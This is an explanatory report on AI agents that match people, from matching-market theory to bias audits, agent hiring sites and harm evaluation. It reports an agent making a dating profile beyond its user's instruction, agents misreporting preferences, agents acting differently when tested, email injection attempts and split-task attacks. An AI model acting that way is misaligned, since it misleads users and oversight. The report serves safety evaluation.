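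Under a rule called immediate acceptance, which Boston once used for its schools, first-round hires are final. Dora and Eli apply to the bakery, which hires Dora. Finn applies to the garage, which hires him. The garage is now full, so Eli ends up at the library. But Eli would rather work at the garage, and the garage would rather have Eli than Finn. Economists call Eli and the garage a blocking pair because they have a reason to leave their matches for each other. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be unmatched.

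Eli could have avoided the library by falsely ranking the garage first, because the garage would then have hired him in the first round. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof, so it rewards people who know how to misreport their preferences to their advantage.

Deferred acceptance solves both problems by making early decisions temporary. The bakery provisionally keeps Dora and rejects Eli, while the garage provisionally keeps Finn. Eli then applies to the garage, which prefers him to Finn and lets Finn go. Finn applies to the bakery, which prefers Dora to him, and then gets the library. There is no blocking pair, and Eli gets the garage with an honest ranking. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best policy only for the side that applies, because no rule can guarantee stable matches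 and make honesty the best policy for both sides.

Stability has little to do with safety. If the garage's owner harasses his staff and Eli doesn't know, their match is stable but harmful.

### How AI agents behave under these rules

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. The agents represented job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries. In some markets the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, while in others the applicants' agents submitted rankings and a central rule decided the matches. The researchers ran each combination of rule, setting and preferences 100 times.

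Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every combination. Negotiation with randomly assigned partners did so at most 60% of the time. When applicants' agents could choose whom to talk to, the rate was mostly below 70%, though it reached 99% or 100% in a few combinations.

The agents also ranked more honestly than people had in laboratory experiments:

| Rule | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Honest rankings by people | Honest rankings by AI agents |
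|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | About 70% | 87% |
| Applicants choose in random order | No | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The second rule sets aside some employers' preferences so that more applicants get jobs they like. People were more honest under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though lying can benefit applicants only under the second rule. The AI agents were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory predicts. The human figures for random order come from experiments with different instructions, so the comparison in that row is only rough.

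The agents often lied under immediate acceptance, and those that lied frequently got better matches. A company that uses this rule because its human customers rarely exploit it could see more lying once those customers send agents.

Agents sometimes lied even when the matching rule was strategy-proof, meaning that honesty was their best strategy. Under one such rule, based on trading places, Gemini's agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can help. GPT-5.2's agents lied more when the task concerned jobs than when it concerned schools or nurseries, although the mathematics was identical. Some agents named the rules and the best strategies without being told them, presumably because they had learned them from published texts. Agents might do worse with a company's own unpublished rule.

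The experiment also left out the hardest step for a real broker agent, which is working out what its user wants. Each agent received a finished list of preferences and counted as honest if it submitted the same list. A real agent that misunderstood what its user meant by "reliable" could honestly submit the wrong ranking.

### Who gets suggested, and to whom

People also ask language models directly to name institutions or experts. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to recommend master's degrees to 360 invented students of different genders, nationalities and economic classes. The researchers scored each university from 0 to 1 by its place in a world ranking.

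Every model suggested less prestigious universities to students who described themselves as lower class. Mistral-7B's average score was 41% lower for these students than for upper-class students (0.57 compared with 0.96). The gap was 16% for Gemma-7B and 12% for Llama-3.1-8B. If every suggested university had been in the ranking, Mistral's scores would correspond to about 44th place for upper-class students and 514th for lower-class students.

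Some difference may be reasonable, because the students asked for universities likely to accept them, and a cheaper one could suit a poorer student. But the basic request included no grades, so the models were in effect using money as a sign of ability. A poor student with excellent marks might never hear of a university that would have paid her fees. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may behave differently.

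Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and their own checks, and found no evidence that the models favoured men, white scholars or people from rich countries.

Both results could be right, because Shailya and colleagues varied the person asking, while Tian and colleagues kept the request the same and looked at the people suggested. Tian and colleagues also treated a list of leading scholars as neutral, so if 85% of that list were men, a model that suggested 85% men would count as unbiased. The models were also inaccurate when asked for important papers. GPT-4o was right about 15% of the time, Claude 20% and GLM 3%.

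Results from other audits of scholar suggestions conflict more directly. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models including Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B suggest physicists. The models reproduced the field's existing shortage of women, which is consistent with Tian's result. But they also suggested too many white scholars and too few Asian ones, which contradicts it. The two studies covered different fields and mostly different models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

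GPT-4o also looks less fair when it chooses from a list than when it recalls names. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) gave models papers that were identical except for the author's gender. GPT-4o chose too many papers by men even when men were a minority of the authors, while Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common in the list. Choosing from a list is closer to what a broker agent does when it searches for candidates and then picks one.

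*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit of 43 models, also varied who was asking for scholars. It found that requests from South Africa produced less accurate lists, while requests from Japan produced accurate but uniform lists dominated by highly productive scholars. Testing one standard request, as Tian and colleagues did, would miss such differences.

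### What a simulated market leaves out

Bansal and colleagues' measure of welfare cannot record harms such as injury or theft. A contractor who does the work at a good price and then steals the customer's jewellery would score the same as an honest one. A market of 100 customers would also almost never produce a harm as rare as the assaults reported to Uber, unless the researchers added a dangerous provider.

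Businesses in that simulated market also have no reputation to lose. Bad reviews might stop a real dishonest restaurant after a week, so the simulation may overstate the damage from manipulation. But a real fraudster can buy good reviews or change tactics when one fails, and none of the simulated businesses learned from experience.

Each purchase in the marketplace is separate, unlike grooming or romance fraud, in which the offender may spend months gaining someone's trust. The GPT-5.1 experiment did include repeated dealings, and fraud remained widespread, possibly because the customers' agents didn't apply lessons from earlier rounds. A person who had paid for two useless repairs probably would have done so.

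Nobody in these experiments spends their own money or has to live with the result. A real customer might check an agent's choice before paying a builder $5,000, and a real builder has a financial incentive to deceive the agent. Liang's model of AI clones also leaves out such incentives, but they exist on services such as RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people, and MoltMatch, where agents look for dates on their users' behalf.

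## What deployed broker agents have done

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a site where AI agents can hire people for jobs that software can't do, such as photographing a building or collecting a parcel. An agent can book a person directly, or post a task and choose from the people who apply. Anyone can read the site's listings.

### Who posted the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the earliest one appeared. Each poster's ID showed how the task had reached the site. People or programs posted 204 through the ordinary web page. Software posted the other 99, about a third of the total, with 52 coming through keys that let any program post and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

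This doesn't prove that an AI agent decided to post those 99 tasks. One account posted 20 tasks, typically about half a minute apart. Most people can't type that fast, but a person could have told an agent to write 20 listings. Other tasks told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. A person would probably have noticed that mistake, so it is better evidence that nobody checked the listing. The count of 99 could also be too low, because an agent can use a web page just as a person does.

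Workers had no reliable way to tell. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted again on May 31 and found 779 real tasks, all but one on RentAHuman. Of these, 72 (9%) carried a label naming an agent or bot as the poster. The 9% relies on the kind of label that had been almost useless in February, so the steep fall from a third may not be real.

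### What counted as abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar had two people decide independently whether each of 303 tasks was abusive. The two disagreed on 24 tasks and agreed on the other 92%. When they could not settle a disagreement, they counted the task as harmless. The paper reports their agreement as 0.86, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but that doesn't fit the 24 disagreements. If each person called 17% of tasks abusive, they would agree on about 72% by chance, for a score of about 0.71 ((92 − 72) ÷ (100 − 72)), which is still good agreement.

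They ended with 51 abusive tasks, or 16.8% of the total, and described six kinds:

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else to use | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checking on places or people | 12 | $10 |
| Paid following on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups that earn someone a referral reward | 5 | $4 |

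These add up to only 35, and the paper doesn't explain what the remaining tasks were. Its abstract gives $25 as the median price of the abuses, but that is the median for all tasks on the site except two jokes, and most kinds of abuse cost less.

The largest class of tasks is also the hardest to judge. Seven of its 12 tasks came from one automated system and were to phone a public library and report its opening hours. Another was to hand a man a cold drink outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m., and a third was to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. Only the last is plainly alarming. It comes closest to a harmful match because it would bring a stranger to someone who had not agreed to be found.

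Many of the other abusive tasks openly asked for something dishonest, so ordinary moderation could have removed them. The site supplied willing workers, and one request for new email accounts drew 87 applications. But Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found similar abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional freelance site. RentAHuman's share was lower, so the study gives no reason to think that agents made the problem worse. The two frauds it describes in most detail, the email accounts and a stand-in for job interviews, were both posted through the ordinary web page.

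Workers face risks too. In May, YeckehZaare found that 49% of tasks required physical action and 31% asked for proof of identity, which a dishonest poster could misuse. Tasks labelled as from agents required physical action more often than those labelled as from people (75% against 45%). However, the 72 agent-labelled tasks came from only 20 names, and 30 of the tasks were for research fieldwork, so a few unusual customers could explain the difference.

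The site also excludes some people. It told an Iranian lawyer who signed up from Iran that its tasks weren't available there, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

### What the screening rules caught

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple rules for finding abuse, such as flagging any task that asks for new accounts or for payment outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks (17.2%), made up of all 51 abusive tasks and one harmless one.

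The result looks almost perfect partly because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and then tested them on the same tasks. They also re-examined two borderline cases that the rules had flagged, decided to count both as abusive, and did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. A fairer test would use tasks posted later.

None of the seven rules covers tasks that involve checking on a place or person. They can flag such a task only if it has some other feature, such as a request to continue the conversation on WhatsApp, which a careful stalker would leave out.

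### One project, many unaware workers

A harmful project divided into harmless tasks would be hard to stop even with better rules. In a hypothetical example from JURIST, a person tells an agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent gives several workers one small errand each. Each worker reports an ordinary fact about one place, and only the agent combines the facts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent could organise other crimes in the same way, through people who don't know they are taking part in a crime.

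In the earlier example, the danger came from matching an adult with a teenager. Here each match looks safe because the worker is honest and the errand is legal, but several matches together cause harm.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests a month to check or photograph a place, and two stalkers' agents post five each. The ten dangerous requests look like the 990 honest ones, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time can stop the stalkers only by rejecting all 1,000. If the site instead looks for customers who keep asking about places connected to the same person, it might find 12, including both stalkers, and a reviewer could examine them all. This method fails if a stalker's agent spreads its requests over several accounts or sites.

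Criminals could always divide up their work. An agent makes this easier because it can write the errands, choose the workers and combine the answers in minutes. But relying on many strangers gives a plan more ways to fail. If a project needs ten errands and each has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time, though an agent could post the failed ones again. Each additional worker is also another person who might become suspicious.

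JURIST denies that this danger is hypothetical because the site already releases payments automatically, but it cites no crime committed this way. Neither study of RentAHuman reports a divided project, but both would probably have missed one because their coders judged tasks one at a time and couldn't see what the posters did with the answers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, argues that screening has to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. It also warns against generalising about how common abuse is until researchers have repeated the RentAHuman measurements on other sites and at other times.

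### How little work got done

The February listings offered 12,049 places for workers, because some tasks had places for hundreds of people. Workers had filled fewer than one place in 40. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. By the end of May, posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare counted. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

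The shortage of real work caused crowding. People sent at least 30,000 applications for the February tasks, or about 100 for every place filled.

Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters took work without paying. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A single trial can't show how common this is. Posters who gave up on a task may also have marked it as completed.

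Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, gives a harsher account in its blog post *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. Researcher Christopher Helm had downloaded the site's internal data in February and found that every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Some people may still have done work through posted tasks, because the site handles those separately from direct bookings.

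Much of the remaining activity was publicity. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, offered himself for hire for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Every task he found was advertising for AI start-ups. One was to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

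In *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a …*, Wilkins describes an agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's operators said it had chosen him from about 70 candidates, but they stepped in a few times and had to tell it what his pictures showed. Even in this well-documented case, it is therefore hard to say how much of the hiring the agent did. The man complained that nobody had paid him, while the operators said they had sent the $270.

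RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and lists sign-holding campaigns first among its services, but does not give the number of completed tasks. Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, has a page titled *RentAHuman* that mentions data collection for robotics firms and a trial of a laundromat managed by AI, but gives no results from either.

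Without a count of the introductions agents have made, nobody can calculate how often those introductions lead to harm. The February figures imply at most 295 filled places. Even if all of those jobs had ended safely, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1%. Uber's published rate of serious assault reports is one in 700,000 trips, so a few hundred jobs can't show whether being hired by an agent is more or less dangerous than taking an Uber.

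### MoltMatch and the profile nobody requested

Many of the agents on the dating site MoltMatch run on OpenClaw, a tool that people install themselves and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp. The news agency AFP investigated the site in early 2026, and The Star published AFP's report in *Hot bots*.

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, wanted to see what his OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent created a MoltMatch profile for him and began screening possible dates. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was. He had not yet matched with anyone.

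Luo had authorised the agent to join platforms that he didn't name. The agent inferred that these could include a dating site, which fits the words of his instruction. It also inferred that it could describe him to strangers and judge them on his behalf, which goes well beyond them. AFP doesn't quote the full instruction or report whether Luo had told the agent that he was single, so the case is better evidence that agents read vague requests broadly than that they disobey clear ones. The agent would have avoided the problem by asking Luo before it joined.

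AFP also found that the site's third most popular profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and had not consented. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably connected an agent to a fake account on X that used Chong's pictures. If he is right, a human stole the photographs and the agent only used the account.

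Retellings have blurred this difference. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that OpenClaw itself used a real person's photos to make a fake profile, which AFP did not report. The Taipei Times article is a shorter version of the AFP report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

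The "June Wu" profile had nine matches. Each could have led someone to trust a woman who didn't exist, though AFP doesn't report that anyone lost money or met in person. If nine matches were enough for third place, the site had probably made very few introductions.

### Fake dating apps and an AI shop manager

A larger case involves deception more than matching. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for Americans, according to CNA's *They did actually feel real* (2026). Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. A fake persona deceives whoever meets it, so most of this harm would have occurred even if the apps had paired people at random.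 The pairing would matter if the apps showed the personas more often to the users most likely to pay.

Agents have also recruited staff for ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened a café whose lead agent advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they are much better protected than someone who takes a task on RentAHuman.

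The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna spent months warning one of its hires and arranging extra training for them. Luna recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

This suggests that Luna was slow to end a poor match, but one dismissal can't show whether it chooses worse than human managers, who also make bad hires. A fair comparison would have Luna and several experienced managers rank the same applicants, then follow the people they hired. To find out whether Luna overlooks good candidates, Andon Labs would also have to keep records of everyone Luna rejected.

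## How to evaluate a matching system for harm

Most safety tests of AI systems grade one output at a time as acceptable or not. Such a test would miss the fivefold rise in risky pairs in the earlier example of 100,000 adults and 100,000 teenagers, because the profiles stayed the same. To detect the rise, the tester has to record who saw each profile.

Grading outputs one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several matches, such as errands that together reveal someone's routine. It also misses harm from a match that never happened.

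### What AI developers test

People already use general-purpose AI agents to find other people. According to Outlook Business' *GPT-6 Astra Explained*, OpenAI's examples of what its GPT-6 Astra model can do include finding a cat sitter and searching for a job. A cat sitter gets the keys to the customer's home, so a bad choice could lead to theft or more serious harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and web browsing. Without extra instructions on when to ask permission, Astra contacted outsiders without authorisation at a rate of 1.7%, compared with 12.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure whether the recipient was a safe choice, so an agent that introduced a widow to a fraudster would pass if it had asked her permission first.

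Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with each response or conversation graded. Anthropic also gave the model 112 harmful computer tasks, some involving surveillance, and the model refused 85.7% of them. Refusal is a good measure when the request itself is harmful, but a request for a cat sitter is harmless, and the risk lies in whom the agent picks.

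One of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests comes closer. Outside testers split attacks into harmless-looking tasks, without showing the model the target or the goal. They obtained a working attack in four of ten sessions, each time with help from a weaker AI model. Testers could use the same method to check whether an agent would help someone trace a person if the work were split into separate tasks.

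None of these tests scores the agent's choice of person, though either company may run such a test without publishing it. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's newer models, lists similar headings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that act against their developers' intentions or help with biological or chemical weapons. An agent that introduced a few hundred people to fraudsters would do far less harm than that.

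*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources. It used seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. None covers whom a system connects, so the study would not have counted a test of this even if a developer had published one. It also left out effects that depend on how people use a model, partly because developers often know little about particular applications. That reason is weaker when the developer also runs the agent, as with OpenAI's "dots", agents that work continuously and follow up by text message, email and Slack.

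### Naming the pairings and labelling examples

An evaluation should start with a written list of harmful pairings, because testers who decide what to count after seeing the results can choose whatever makes the system look safe. Each entry should be specific enough to count, such as "an adult who sent requests to more than 20 children last month, suggested to a child who shares no school, family or club with him", rather than "unsafe contact". Each entry needs a comparison group so that everyone calculates the over-representation ratio in the same way. Moderators, police officers and victims should contribute to the list, since they know about different dangers.

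The evaluators then collect examples of harmful and harmless pairs. In some of the harmful pairs, each profile should look innocent on its own. Suppose a court has ordered a man not to contact his former wife, who has moved away and changed her name. Both profiles are unremarkable, but the two still share acquaintances, so friend-suggestion software could lead him to her. The evaluators should label this pair as harmful and also include two harmless pairs, the man with an old colleague and the woman with a new neighbour. Software that rejects every match for the man or the woman would then get at least one of the harmless pairs wrong.

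Confirmed cases of abuse are the best source of harmful pairs, but evaluators must give the system only the data that existed just before the match. If the record includes the offender's later ban, the system can reject the pair using information it would not have had at the time.

Where confirmed cases are scarce, evaluators can create test cases by altering real records. OpenAI did this to test the software that reviews its dots' actions. It made small edits to records of employees' agents at work so that an allowed action became a forbidden one, for example by deleting the user's permission. It made 30 examples of each type. Evaluators of a matching system could likewise change one fact about a pair, such as whether the court order exists.

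Good results on labelled pairs can be misleading because harmful pairs are far more common among the test examples than in real life. Suppose the software flags 95% of harmful pairs and 1% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 pairs of each kind, it flags 480, and 475 of those (99%) are harmful. If one real pair in a million is harmful, it flags about 10,500 harmless pairs for every harmful one it catches.

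### Replaying past data and running silently

In a replay, evaluators give the new software past requests, with only the data available at the time, and record whom it would have matched. They can then count the harmful pairings on their list. OpenAI compared its models in a similar way, rerunning more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra. It found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that its employees may use the models differently from customers.

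Replaying past cases through new software favours the new software, because injuries are recorded only for matches that the old software made. Suppose 200 of the old software's matches led to known injuries, and the new software would have repeated 80 of them. The new software looks 60% safer, but it would also have made other matches, whose outcomes are unknown.

If the old software chose partly at random and the company recorded the probabilities, evaluators can reduce this bias by giving each past injury a weight:

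Weight = probability of the match under the new software ÷ probability under the old software

An injury counts three times if the match that led to it had a 2% chance under the old software and has a 6% chance under the new. The method gives no information about pairs that the old software never matched. It is also unreliable for pairs it matched very rarely, because one injury with a weight of 50 can dominate the result.

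The company can next run the new software on live requests without showing anyone its suggestions. This exposes problems that a replay can miss, such as errors with accounts created that morning. If the old and new software agree on 900,000 of a million requests, reviewers can concentrate on the other 100,000.

After three months, the company can compare how many of the people each version picked have since lost their accounts for abuse. This comparison is also biased towards the new software, because the people the old version picked met others through its suggestions and so had more chances to offend and get caught.

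A silent run cannot show whether users would have accepted the new suggestions. It also creates a moral problem, because the new software may flag a match as dangerous while the old software is still making it. The company should decide beforehand which warnings it will act on, and record each time it acts on one.

### Releasing in stages and following people

The company can then release the software in stages, to 1% of users, then 10%, and finally everyone, with rules set in advance for when to stop. On a service that makes 10 million matches a day, the first stage produces 700,000 matches in a week. Even if none leads to an injury, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 233,000 matches. The first stage can therefore rule out only a very dangerous failure, and the stopping rules have to use more frequent events, such as users blocking their matches.

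Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If the company checks the accumulating results ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when both versions are equally safe. Statisticians can adjust the threshold to prevent this, but the company may reasonably accept more false alarms if that lets it stop a harmful release sooner. It must also check for interference, since dangerous users may turn to people outside the test.

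Regulators may not allow staged releases to children. In March 2026, Ofcom told platforms to end product testing on children, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). If that demand covers staged releases, platforms will have to rely more on replays and silent runs for young users. Releasing the software to adults first wouldn't show how 13-year-olds respond to it.

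After release, the company should record whether the people in each match accepted it, messaged each other, met and came to harm. It should choose the follow-up period in advance and make it long enough for slow harms such as grooming to appear. It should also survey people who have left, since someone who has been assaulted may delete the app without reporting it.

### How many matches an evaluation needs

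If the true rate of injury is p, the chance of seeing no injuries in n independent matches is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n matches without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a service makes a million matches without an injury, the upper limit on its injury rate is three per million. A service would need 2.1 million matches without a case to rule out a rate as high as the one in 700,000 that Uber published for serious assault reports. If one injury occurs in n matches, the upper limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

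The formula requires independent matches. OpenAI tried 2,638 times to manipulate its dots with malicious emails and never succeeded, which gives an upper limit of about 0.11% on the success rate. But the attempts came in 100 series, and within each series an AI attacker kept refining one email. If the attempts in a series tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 100 and the limit closer to 3%.

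Comparing two versions takes far more data. When both rates are small, the number of matches needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| What changes | Old rate | New rate | Matches needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
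| Injuries fall by half | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 47 million |
| Injuries fall by 10% | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 in 1 million | 1.5 billion |
| Injuries fall by half, but victims report only one in ten | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 470 million |
| Blocks fall by half | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 |

With 47 million matches in each group, the company should expect about 47 injuries under the old version and 24 under the new. A service that makes a million matches a day could finish this comparison in about three months, while a dating app that makes 20,000 a day would need 13 years.

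### Earlier signs and how they mislead

Because injuries are rare, companies usually have to rely on counts of blocks, reports and unwanted messages. These counts are useful for comparing two versions of a matching system only if the version that reduces them also reduces injuries.

Suppose 1% of matches end in a block, one in a million leads to an assault, and 60% of assaults follow a block. Then only about one block in 17,000 comes before an assault. The company could halve the number of blocks by matching people with more similar interests, so that fewer conversations are dull, without preventing any assaults.

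The number of blocks can also fall while harm increases. A child who trusts a groomer has no reason to block him, so software that matched groomers with more trusting children would reduce blocks and increase abuse. Counts of unwanted messages can miss harm too. A company may scan messages for sexual language, but a patient offender can stay polite until the conversation moves to another app. Victims can only report harm they recognise, and someone sending money to a romance scammer may not recognise the scam for months.

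A company can check these signs against confirmed cases. If 120 of 200 confirmed grooming cases involved a block or report before the abuse, a company relying on those signs would have missed the other 80. It can also check whether past changes that reduced the signs also reduced injuries, although few services are likely to have enough injury data. Asking a random sample of users about unwanted contact provides another measure.

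### When easier reporting looks like more harm

A safety feature can appear to increase harm if it makes reporting easier. Suppose a service has 1,000 incidents a month and victims report 10% of them, so the company receives 100 reports. The company then adds a prompt after each conversation that asks users whether anything went wrong. The prompt deters some offenders, and incidents fall to 800. But victims now report 20% of them, so reports rise to 160.

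A manager who judged the prompt by the number of reports would remove it, and could make the service appear safer by hiding the report button in a distant menu.

When testing new matching software, the company can avoid this problem by first giving everyone the prompt and waiting for the number of reports to settle, so that both groups in the test have the same way to report. This works if the new software doesn't affect people's willingness to report. To test the prompt itself, the company could give it to half the users and send everyone the same survey about unwanted contact.

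Ofcom's *Volume 2 service design and user choice* gives another reason not to treat a rise in reports as a failure. Ofcom expects services with easy reporting to be more likely to detect and deal with illegal content, provided they act on the complaints.

### Simulating longer periods

Some effects take years to appear. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, suggestions reduced inequality at first but increased it after the suggestions stopped. A company can look further ahead by simulating its network with the acceptance and contact rates it measured after release. It should first run the simulation from two-year-old data and check whether the result resembles the present network. It should also vary the assumptions that matter most, such as whether people drop old contacts when they add new ones.

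Repeating a short test every month is no substitute for a long one. Chee and colleagues studied a method that chooses the best recommendations for users' current tastes, lets those tastes change, and then chooses again. They proved that its results can be arbitrarily far from those of the best policy. If the same is true when software recommends people, a company that retests its software on fresh data each month, assuming each time that users won't change, could make a similar mistake. The software might pass every test while users gradually moved towards more dangerous contacts.

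### A test for broker agents

Several published tests cover related dangers. AgentHarm gives agents openly harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and cybercrime, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025). *ASTRA* (2025) describes HAICOSYSTEM, in which simulated users with bad intentions try over a long conversation to get an agent to help them, for example, obtain illegal drugs. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) sorts the malicious goals in such tests into harmful behaviour, wasted resources, worse performance and leaked private data. An unsafe introduction could count as harmful behaviour, but the paper gives other examples, such as investment scams and misinformation.

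*Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) comes closest to evaluating a matching system for harm. The researchers measured how often an agent helped people who wanted to manipulate someone, and how often it gave useful protection to the victims. They used Llama 3.2, a model that can run on an ordinary computer, with simulated tools and a separate AI judge. They did not test the agent's choice of whom to introduce.

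To test that choice, researchers need a population in which they know who is dangerous. The open-source marketplace that Bansal and colleagues built is a good starting point. It lists contractors with features such as background-checked staff, and researchers can add reviews and ratings. Only customers' agents can start a search now, so researchers would have to let businesses search for customers too, as fraudsters do.

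The population might contain 500 customers and 1,000 providers, such as cleaners and carers. A hundred customers would be vulnerable, for example because they had recently lost a partner, and 100 providers would be dangerous. A careful search would turn up a warning, such as a conviction under a former name, for only half of the dangerous providers. Including the other half would show how much risk remains even with a careful agent. Another 100 providers would be harmless but look suspicious, perhaps because they share a name with an offender. Without them, an agent could score well by rejecting anyone it had the slightest doubt about.

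Some test requests would be ordinary, such as finding a carer for an elderly father. Others would come in sets of five errands, each harmless alone, such as photographing an office entrance or asking when an evening class ends. Each set would have two versions. In the harmful version, all five errands concern the same woman, who doesn't know the customer, while in the harmless version they concern five unrelated people. Both versions use the same errands, so an agent can't pass by recognising suspicious words. Researchers should also spread some sets over several accounts to test whether the agent's caution depends on seeing all five errands.

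The test needs two scores:

Harmful introduction rate = harmful introductions made ÷ opportunities to make one

Wrongful refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

For the errands, sending a worker on the final errand of a harmful set would count as a harmful introduction. For ordinary requests, invented results might look like this:

| Agent's method | Chose a dangerous provider | Refused a harmless request |
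|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 10% | 0% |
| Takes the first reply | 20% | 0% |
| Searches for warnings first | 5% | 4% |

The agent that takes the first reply does worse than chance because the example assumes that dangerous providers answer sooner. The researchers should also record how often each agent passes over the harmless providers who look suspicious, because those providers would lose work even when the customer's request succeeded.

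Because dangerous providers are so common in this population, about 200 independent requests per agent are enough to distinguish a 20% rate from a 10% rate. Running 20 requests ten times each would give less information. These rates would not apply to a real market with fewer dangerous providers. The over-representation ratio, which is 2 for the agent that takes the first reply, might apply better if real dangerous providers behave like the simulated ones.

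An agent may also behave more carefully if it recognises that it is being tested, which OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation of its own results. Basing the requests on real ones would make the test harder to recognise. Using simulated people is another weakness, and is part of the reason Anthropic called its test of influence campaigns inconclusive. To check the test, an operator could follow real introductions made by several agents, give every customer and provider the same survey, and see whether the agents that did badly in the test also did badly in use.

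## Which preventive measures work and what they cost

A service can intervene when someone signs up, when its software chooses and ranks candidates, and when one person tries to contact another. Almost every measure that prevents harmful matches also prevents some good ones.

### Keeping known offenders out

Banning a dangerous person protects everyone he might have met through the service, but he can move to a competitor. Olson (2026) reports in *Women-only option for Uber goes nationwide in U.S* that Uber and Lyft created a shared database in 2021 of drivers they had removed over complaints of sexual assault and other crimes. Meta helped found Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about predatory accounts, according to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026).

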